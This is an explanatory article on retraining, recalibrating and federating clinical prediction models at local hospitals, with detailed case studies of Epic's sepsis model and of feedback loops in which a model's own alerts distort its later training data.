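At the two single hospitals, a network trained from scratch on 5% of the local data did much worse than the unchanged outside model, and at one of them it was barely better than chance. With all the local data, the network trained from scratch beat the unchanged model everywhere, but fully retraining the outside model still usually worked better.

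A hospital can also take the vendor's design and train it from scratch. PERISCOPE, a commercial system, predicts infections after surgery from 56 inputs. It uses decision trees, which are harder to fine-tune than a neural network. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues developed it at Leiden University Medical Centre (*Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, 2024). They then repeated the training procedure with local records at Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands and a hospital in Genk, Belgium.

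| Infection within 30 days | Radboud, original | Radboud, retrained | Genk, original | Genk, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | −0.41 | −0.06 | −1.08 | −0.02 |

This is among the best evidence for local retraining, because the test patients had surgery in 2022 and 2023, after the training data ended in 2021. Recalibration could not have produced the gains in AUROC. But it might have fixed much of the problem at Genk, where the original model ranked patients well but estimated odds of infection that were roughly three times too high. The study compared only the original and retrained models, so it doesn't show how much recalibration alone would have helped.

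Radboud retrained on 58,575 procedures and Genk on 69,410, more data than most hospitals could match, though the researchers had set a minimum of 10,000. Several of the researchers work for or hold a stake in the company that makes PERISCOPE. Epic's current sepsis model is similar in that each hospital trains it on its own records.

Adapting an existing model can work as well as rebuilding it. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that predicts whether people will need help with everyday activities such as dressing. They moved it from the US veterans' health system to a much larger nursing-home population. For predictions a year ahead, the average AUROC fell from 0.725 to 0.592. Adapting the model raised it to 0.683, and a rebuilt model reached 0.682. Even small portions of the new data helped,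 and each further portion added less.

A second version of the tool, which also uses an earlier assessment of the same person, showed a suspiciously large improvement. Its AUROC for predictions a year ahead rose from 0.772 in the original population to 0.960 after adaptation, the same as for predictions three months ahead. A hospital that saw such a jump should look for a data error before crediting the method. Both results come from held-out patients in the same dataset, with no separate test on later patients.

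### Training with other hospitals

A hospital with too few patients can borrow strength from others without seeing their records. In federated learning, the model's parameters travel and the patient data stay where they are:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own patients.
3. Each hospital returns only the changed parameters.
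4. The server averages them into a new shared model and sends it out again, until further rounds stop improving it.

Suppose one hospital with 3,000 patients estimates a coefficient of 0.8 for kidney disease, and another with 1,000 patients estimates 0.4. If the server weights the two coefficients by number of patients, the shared model's coefficient is 0.7.

Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, tested federated learning with data from all 16 Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves through a catheter. The models predicted death within 30 days. The hospitals treated 16,661 patients in nine years, but only 3.4% died, an average of about 35 deaths per hospital. Models trained at single hospitals had an AUROC of 0.65, the federated model 0.67, and a model trained on the pooled records 0.68.

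Federated learning thus achieved most of the gain from pooling, but that gain was small. It also produces a single model for all hospitals. When the researchers tested the federated model on hospitals left out of its training, its predicted risks were miscalibrated at 44% of them, the same share as for the pooled model. A participating hospital may therefore still need to recalibrate. The recalibration step in the main analysis also combined predictions and outcomes from all the hospitals, so the process did not keep their data fully separate. All the tests used patients from the same nine years.

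Continual learning is a simpler arrangement, in which the model is trained at one hospital after another. An international study in NEJM AI used it to train a model that measures, on chest X-rays, the distance between the tip of a breathing tube and the point where the windpipe divides. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025) describes the study, which covered 2,313 patients at 23 hospitals in 12 countries. Each hospital supplied only about 50 images for training.

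The original model's average error was 16.39 mm. Fine-tuning it on 50 images from the hospital that would use it cut the error to 12.49 mm, and continual learning, which also used images from other hospitals, cut it to 10.58 mm. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from the hospital's own images.

*Week 262* of Doctor Penguin, a newsletter whose writers include members of the research team, adds that accuracy improved as more hospitals took part. It recommends the method for hospitals with limited IT because it is simpler than federated learning. Most of the images date from 2021, and neither account describes a test on later patients. A model retrained at one hospital after another can also forget what it learned at earlier ones, which is one of several ways retraining can do harm.

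Fifty images were enough here partly because every image has a distance to measure. Fifty ward patients would include about two with the disease.

### Choosing how much to change

*Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer blood tests, recommends choosing a change based on what is wrong with the model and how much data is available. If the model ranks local patients well but its predicted risks are inaccurate, recalibration may be enough. If the inputs have different effects locally, the model may need new coefficients.

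The closed testing procedure is a formal statistical method for deciding how much of a model to change. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* explains that the procedure compares four options: keeping the model as it is, changing the intercept (a), changing both the intercept and the slope (b), and re-estimating all the coefficients. It selects the last option only if there is clear evidence in the data that the coefficients differ from the original ones.

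The procedure can still make a model worse when samples are small. In the lung transplant study, when it used one quarter's data at a time, it made 12 updates and re-estimated every coefficient in five of them. The updated model's AUROC was 0.575, worse than that of the model without updates. With two quarters' data, it reached 0.602.

A hospital can supplement the procedure with a trial on its own later patients. Suppose it has two years of data from the ward tool, with 40 cases a month. It could use the first 18 months to recalibrate one copy of the model and retrain another, then test both on the last six months. The 240 cases in those six months would be enough to measure an AUROC of 0.75 to within about 0.04, and the difference between the two models could be measured more precisely because both are tested on the same patients. If retraining improved the AUROC by only 0.01 and both copies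 were well calibrated, the hospital would have little reason to choose the retrained one. A gain of 0.05, like the one at Radboud, would be a much better reason to do the extra work.

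## A sepsis model that each hospital trains for itself

Epic's sepsis model is the largest documented test of a vendor-designed model that hospitals train on their own patients. Version 1, released in 2018, was one fixed model for every hospital. Hospitals can train version 2, released in 2022, on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to figures from Epic in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

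### One fixed model for every hospital

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. It scored each patient's record from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

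According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would miss even more cases, and its AUROC would stay at 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blames the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

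Its accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Repeating what doctors already suspect

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, which created a problem researchers call label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and the score rises. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the model seems to have predicted it, although the doctor had already acted.

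*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan by discarding the model's later scores in stages.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
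| Only those before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An alert is most useful when nobody has yet acted, but in that situation (the last row) the model did no better than chance. This situation matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the criteria were met.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the record contains less information earlier in a stay, not because of leakage. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Scarce early data might therefore account for more than half of the 0.15 drop.

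### How a hospital trains version 2

According to internal Epic documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began to recommend training the model on a hospital's own data, adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained and tested its copy:

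1. Epic fixed the model's architecture, its inputs and the settings for training. The architecture is a gradient-boosted ensemble, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
2. The hospital group matched each input to its own records, for example by finding where it stored a particular laboratory result.
3. It trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters (visits or stays) from January to May 2023.
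4. From March to August 2024, it ran the model in silent mode, producing a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes.
5. It compared those scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters.

The test patients all came after the training patients, and the researchers found no decline in performance during the test.

Epic advises hospitals to train the model on at least 35,000 encounters, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). At Mass General Brigham's sepsis rate of 2.9%, that many encounters would include about 1,000 sepsis cases. The hospital group trained its model on roughly seven times as many encounters. A large hospital may have 35,000 encounters in a few months, but a small one could need years.

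The trained model had an AUROC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from separating very ill patients from people well enough to leave, which is usually the easier task.

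### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it on its own past patients. The researchers set each system's threshold for 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
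| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, but at least 74% of the encounters it flagged did not involve sepsis. Michigan's results match those of the ward tool in the first section.

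Version 2 did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a stay is harder to predict because the patients are often already ill for other reasons.

The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Epic advises ignoring the model's unreliable scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there to about 42%. No warning system could have given much notice for them, but a hospital shouldn't expect the model to catch 60% of everyone with sepsis.

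Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The mix of patients may have changed in that analysis, since another measure of accuracy improved.

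### Copying another hospital's threshold

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because its own threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14. Michigan had 1,345 encounters with sepsis in four months, so each 10-point loss of sensitivity would have meant about 135 more missed cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases but raised more false alerts. Emory had 52,540 encounters without sepsis in two months, so each one-point loss of specificity would have added about 525 false alerts.

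The same score means different things at different hospitals because each hospital has trained its own set of trees on its own patients. The score also isn't a probability. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

Epic suggests a starting threshold of 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. A threshold of 6, carried over from version 1, would be worse. At Tufts Medicine, the three-hospital system near Boston that Tuttle and colleagues studied, at least a quarter of hospitalisations reached a score of 13 with version 2, so a threshold of 6 would have flagged more than that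 share.

The same threshold can also work differently for different patients within a hospital. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 and 35% among those under 34, though the younger group had only 54 cases. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and 1% of the younger ones. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

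### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the record. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three sets of rules:

- Sepsis-3, common in research and used to train version 2, combines suspected infection with failing organs. Cultures and antibiotics count as signs of suspected infection.
- SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting, combines signs of inflammation throughout the body with failing organs.
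- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and failing organs.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, by which more than twice as many patients had sepsis. A hospital comparing two vendors' figures therefore has to check that both used the same definition.

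The definition of sepsis may also explain some of the disagreement over version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that measured an AUROC of 0.83 for it using diagnosis codes, which resemble the billing codes that Epic had trained it on. Patel and colleagues cite two Michigan studies in which a threshold of 6 gave positive predictive values of 12% and 8%. They attribute the gap to differences between sites, but the studies were done at the same site. They covered different periods and used different definitions, under which 6.6% and 4.9% of hospitalisations involved sepsis.

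Even studies that use Sepsis-3 can apply it differently. Wong and colleagues measured organ failure with a detailed score based partly on laboratory tests, while Tuttle and colleagues used a short bedside version. Both studies required cultures and antibiotics, so they would count a patient with untreated sepsis as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient as false. Epic reduced the role of antibiotic orders in the model's inputs, but the orders still help determine which patients are labeled septic in its training data.

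### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The model scores a patient every 15 minutes, or 288 times over a three-day stay. Researchers can judge the model once per patient, usually by the highest score, or judge every score by whether sepsis follows within a set number of hours. The per-patient method is useful to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist, because it measures whether the model ever flags the right patients. A nurse looking at an alert needs to know whether this patient is likely to develop sepsis soon, which the per-score method measures.

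Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts per true alert when judged once per patient. The AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts per true alert, when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the four-system study, the positive predictive value fell from 13–26% per patient to 2–4% per prediction with a four-hour window.

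Scoring the model once per patient makes it look better than it is. Patients without sepsis at Tufts had little time to trigger a false alert, because they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis. But scoring each prediction can be too harsh, because an alert ten hours before sepsis begins counts as false if the limit is eight hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though it doesn't make them more accurate. At Tufts, however, muting for eight hours cut the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alert could silence a later one that came just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the system with muting turned on, since its staff will use it that way.

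### How much local training contributed

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, but Epic introduced local training at the same time as it changed the algorithm, the inputs and the outcome, and any of these changes could have produced the improvement. Wong and colleagues also tested both versions against Sepsis-3, which only version 2 had been trained to predict. Alerts from version 2 may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, although sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels. All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study can't show how it would have performed without local training.

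Tufts used Epic's "global" version 2 without local training, so it provides the nearest comparison. Its AUROC per patient was 0.86, in the middle of the 0.82 to 0.92 range at the four systems that trained their own copies. This suggests that the redesign alone accounts for much of the gain over version 1.

Local training looks more beneficial when Emory is compared with Tufts, which had nearly the same sepsis rate. Emory's model caught a similar share of cases, but 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 14.5% at Tufts. However, the two hospital systems treat different patients, and the studies measured performance differently. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used only the highest score from the last eight hours before onset, while Wong and colleagues also counted earlier scores. This difference probably made the Tufts results look worse.

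A hospital could test whether local training improves the model for its own patients by running the global model and its locally trained copy side by side in silent mode. If each model's threshold were set to catch the same share of sepsis cases, the difference in false alerts would show the effect of local training.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Their search ended in August 2025, and their pooled sepsis result covers only version 1 of the sepsis model.

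| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed almost as well in outside tests as Epic had reported, so a fixed model doesn't always do much worse elsewhere. But its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across the tests, so the average overstates how well it worked at some hospitals. The sepsis average also rests on fewer institutions than its 11 results suggest, because nine came from a single hospital network and the other two from Michigan during overlapping periods.

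Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has built-in local training to address differences between sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Differences remained after local training, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems.

### Effects on patients

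Better predictions help patients only if clinicians treat them sooner or more appropriately. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Epic responded to Kamran's study by pointing to research on version 1 that found patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Faster treatment is compatible with Kamran's results, because an alert might hurry a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

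The mortality figure is less convincing. Dutta and colleagues note that it comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes. If the new alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with sepsis would fall even if nobody's treatment improved.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. One health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians in August 2024, and over the next four months 1.21% of inpatients died. The researchers estimated that 1.82% would have died without the model. 43.5% of patients received antibiotics, compared with an expected 47.0%, so the alerts did not seem to cause more overtreatment. But the researchers based the expected figures on patients from the previous 14 months, so any other improvement in care during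 those four months would also appear as a benefit of the model.

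## How retraining on local data can make a model worse

When alerts help clinicians prevent illness, they also change the records the hospital will later use to retrain its model. Fewer high-risk patients fall ill, so a model retrained only on their data and outcomes will underestimate the risk such patients face without treatment. Retraining can also fail for other reasons, for example because the records include too few patients or contain wrong diagnoses. These faults are hard to notice because the retrained model may match or beat the old one on the hospital's own tests.

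### When alerts prevent what they predict

Suppose a tool predicts kidney injury and raises an alert when the risk is above 30%. One group of 1,000 similar patients has a 40% risk without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating all 1,000, which halves the risk. The hospital then retrains the model on those patients' records, without any information about who was treated.

| Model in use | Predicted risk for this group | Alerts | Kidney injuries per 1,000 |
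|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | 400 |
| Original | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 400 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 200 |

The retrained model predicts a 20% risk because 20% of the treated patients developed kidney injury. This is below the alert threshold, so the alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients, and 200 more of the next 1,000 develop kidney injury. A second retraining, on the records of those untreated patients, brings the alerts back. Recalibration would cause the same harm because it would also lower the predicted risk to match the records.

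If doctors treat more intensively as the score rises, repeated retraining may settle on a misleading score instead of alternating. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The patient is then undertreated even though the prediction is accurate.

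*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% specificity after one retraining. If those figures are percentage points, the retrained model would raise 90 to 390 more false alarms per 1,000 survivors.

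Using one model can also make the data less suitable for training another. When the researchers built the mortality model after a kidney-injury model had come into use, the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the link between patients' early data and their survival changes. Using both models at once reduced the effective accuracy of each by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the results depend on clinicians' behaviour and the treatment's effectiveness, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

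Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a model used nationally to estimate a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Family doctors have been able to see scores from version 3 since about 2012 and may arrange extra care for patients with high ones. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already influencing care (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). If doctors had helped patients with a particular risk factor avoid admission, version 4 might treat that factor as harmless.

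Version 4 is better in other ways. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission than among version 3's top 50,000. To keep that benefit safely, Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This guards against underestimating risk, but it slightly lowers the AUROC and slightly worsens calibration. It also requires running version 3 indefinitely and keeps its overestimates. Nobody can say how much version 3 has distorted the data, because Scotland has no comparable recent records from doctors without access to it. In April 2026, the developers' web page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still described version 4 as the upcoming replacement for version 3.

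A hospital can also be misled into retraining a sound model when its alerts lead to effective treatment. In the kidney example, the original model predicts 40% but the hospital observes 20%, so the model seems to overestimate risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it was, and its positive predictive value about 65% lower.

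### Recovering the untreated risk

A hospital can start by recording which alerts clinicians saw for each patient and what treatment followed. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly begin tracking everyone affected by a model's predictions. Tracking mainly requires storage and staff time, but hospitals can't tell from the log alone what would have happened without the alerts.

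Two obvious ways of using the log can give misleading results. One is to retrain only on patients who received no treatment, but those are often the patients whom doctors judged to be safe. The other is to add treatment to the model's inputs. Because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its predictions for treated patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

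A more reliable method is to withhold the score from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout set, and retrain only on those patients. In the kidney example, withholding alerts from 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 20 more kidney injuries, assuming doctors treated none of those patients without an alert. The hospital would observe a risk of about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 50%, and would know to keep the alerts. Withholding alerts from only 50 patients would lead to about 10 more injuries, but the interval would be 28% to 54%, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the risk was above the 30% threshold.

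Real models have many inputs and need much larger holdout sets. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout set size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent the condition. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, though the calculation relied partly on synthetic data. A second method gave about 13,300 but predicted almost the same total number of cases, so the exact size matters little.

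Withholding scores from the women in the holdout set disadvantages them for the benefit of later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can still be the ethical choice, because the alternatives expose everyone to an inaccurate score. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool and its use becomes the standard of care, patients without a score may be at risk or unfairly receive less attention. This objection is strongest where the tool prevents serious harm, which is also where a bad update would be most dangerous. As with deferred cases, the screen should at least show that the tool has not scored the patient.

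The choice is harder for small hospitals because they would have to withhold the score from a larger share of their patients. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training patients, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A hospital with a hundredth of the patients would then need a holdout set a tenth as large. By that rule, a service with 4,000 pregnancies would withhold the score from about 1,000 women, or a quarter of them.

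Causal modelling avoids withholding scores by estimating how many cases the alerts prevented. The correction that Ansari and colleagues propose can be simplified for this example:

corrected rate = (observed cases + extra patients treated × reduction in risk from treatment) / patients with alerts

The corrected rate here is (200 + 1,000 × 0.20) / 1,000, or 40%. This result depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment lowered the risk by 8 percentage points instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 28% and the alerts would still stop. Such mistakes are likely when the estimate comes from ordinary records, since treated patients usually start out sicker. The method adjusts for recorded differences between patients, but nobody can test whether unrecorded differences matter. It also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts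 and makes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't work for a tool that updates its score every 15 minutes.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

Acting on a prediction can also cause the bad outcome it forecast, as in the palliative-care example from the first section. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then offers radiotherapy only to patients with a good outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

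With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and only those with fast-growing tumours live longer with radiotherapy.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 patients to die within six months, but the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

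To interpret a change in the AUROC, the hospital needs to know whom it treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple case with two kinds of patient, a uniform earlier policy and an unchanged mix of patients:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
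| Treat no one | Treat only those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row applies to many warning tools. If a tool works, high-risk patients do better, which narrows the gap between the groups and lowers the AUROC. A hospital might then withdraw the tool because of its lower AUROC, even though it was saving lives.

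Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example, because the original model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and the hospital observes 20%. But if the hospital retrains the model in response, the new version will predict 20% and appear well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.75. The error is hard to discover because patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, so new records can't show that it would have helped them.

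Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past data and stays well calibrated after it starts guiding treatment, it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either clinicians are treating patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where the change doesn't affect the outcome. Good calibration before and after deployment is therefore not evidence that a treatment model is useful, though a hospital may expect it from a successful model.

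*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients with a prediction of 9% therefore die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's data won't reflect this because none of them receive it.

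The best test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or clinicians have access to the model and others don't. It compares patient survival rather than prediction accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Tracking survival in important patient groups before and after deployment is cheaper and would reveal the fall from 40% to 20%, but other changes in care could also cause such a fall.

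A hospital can avoid the problem at the design stage by using a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the example, this model would show that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and does not change it for slow-growing ones. Ideally, such models are built from randomised trial data. The centre could not build one from its own records because it had no untreated patients for comparison.

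### Recalibrating without knowing the cause

A model's average prediction can be twice the recorded rate for different reasons. Recalibrating the model would be right if the hospital's patients were healthier than the vendor's, but wrong if billing clerks were missing half the cases, and dangerous if the alerts were preventing half of them. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that hospitals should investigate the cause of the gap before adjusting the model.

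They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Developers build it at Hospital A, and researchers at Hospital B find that its risks are wrong there and recalibrate it. The mismatch arises because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. Which version is better depends on what other hospitals do and what Hospital B plans to do:

| Pathology practice | Better version |
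|---|---|
| A is typical and B is unusual | The original, for most hospitals |
| B is typical and A is unusual | The recalibrated one, for most hospitals |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the hospital's method |
| A third method is also common | A new version for hospitals using that method |
| A is typical and B is about to adopt its method | The original, even at B |

Swaminathan and colleagues say that automatically using the recalibrated model could cause outright harm in the first and last cases. The argument is weaker for a hospital that adapts a model only for itself. In the first case, the harm comes from giving Hospital B's version to others. Hospital B is unusual, so it still needs that version while its practice stays the same. The last case, however, applies to a single hospital, and only someone who knows about the planned change in pathology could prevent the mistake.

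A model for predicting suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows the value of finding out why performance appears to have dropped before retraining. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* how many patients clinicians would have to screen to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021 after the medical center began using the model on a much broader group of patients. The figure for the original group was only 22, so the model had not deteriorated for them. Retraining might still have helped the new patients, but the medical center first had to decide whether to screen them at all.

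Knowing the cause can also help other hospitals. In one prostate cancer model, family history had a different effect in research data than in clinical records. Researchers asked every participant about it, while doctors often recorded only striking cases, such as a close relative who developed aggressive cancer when young. Any hospital that knows how its doctors record family history can use this finding without collecting new data.

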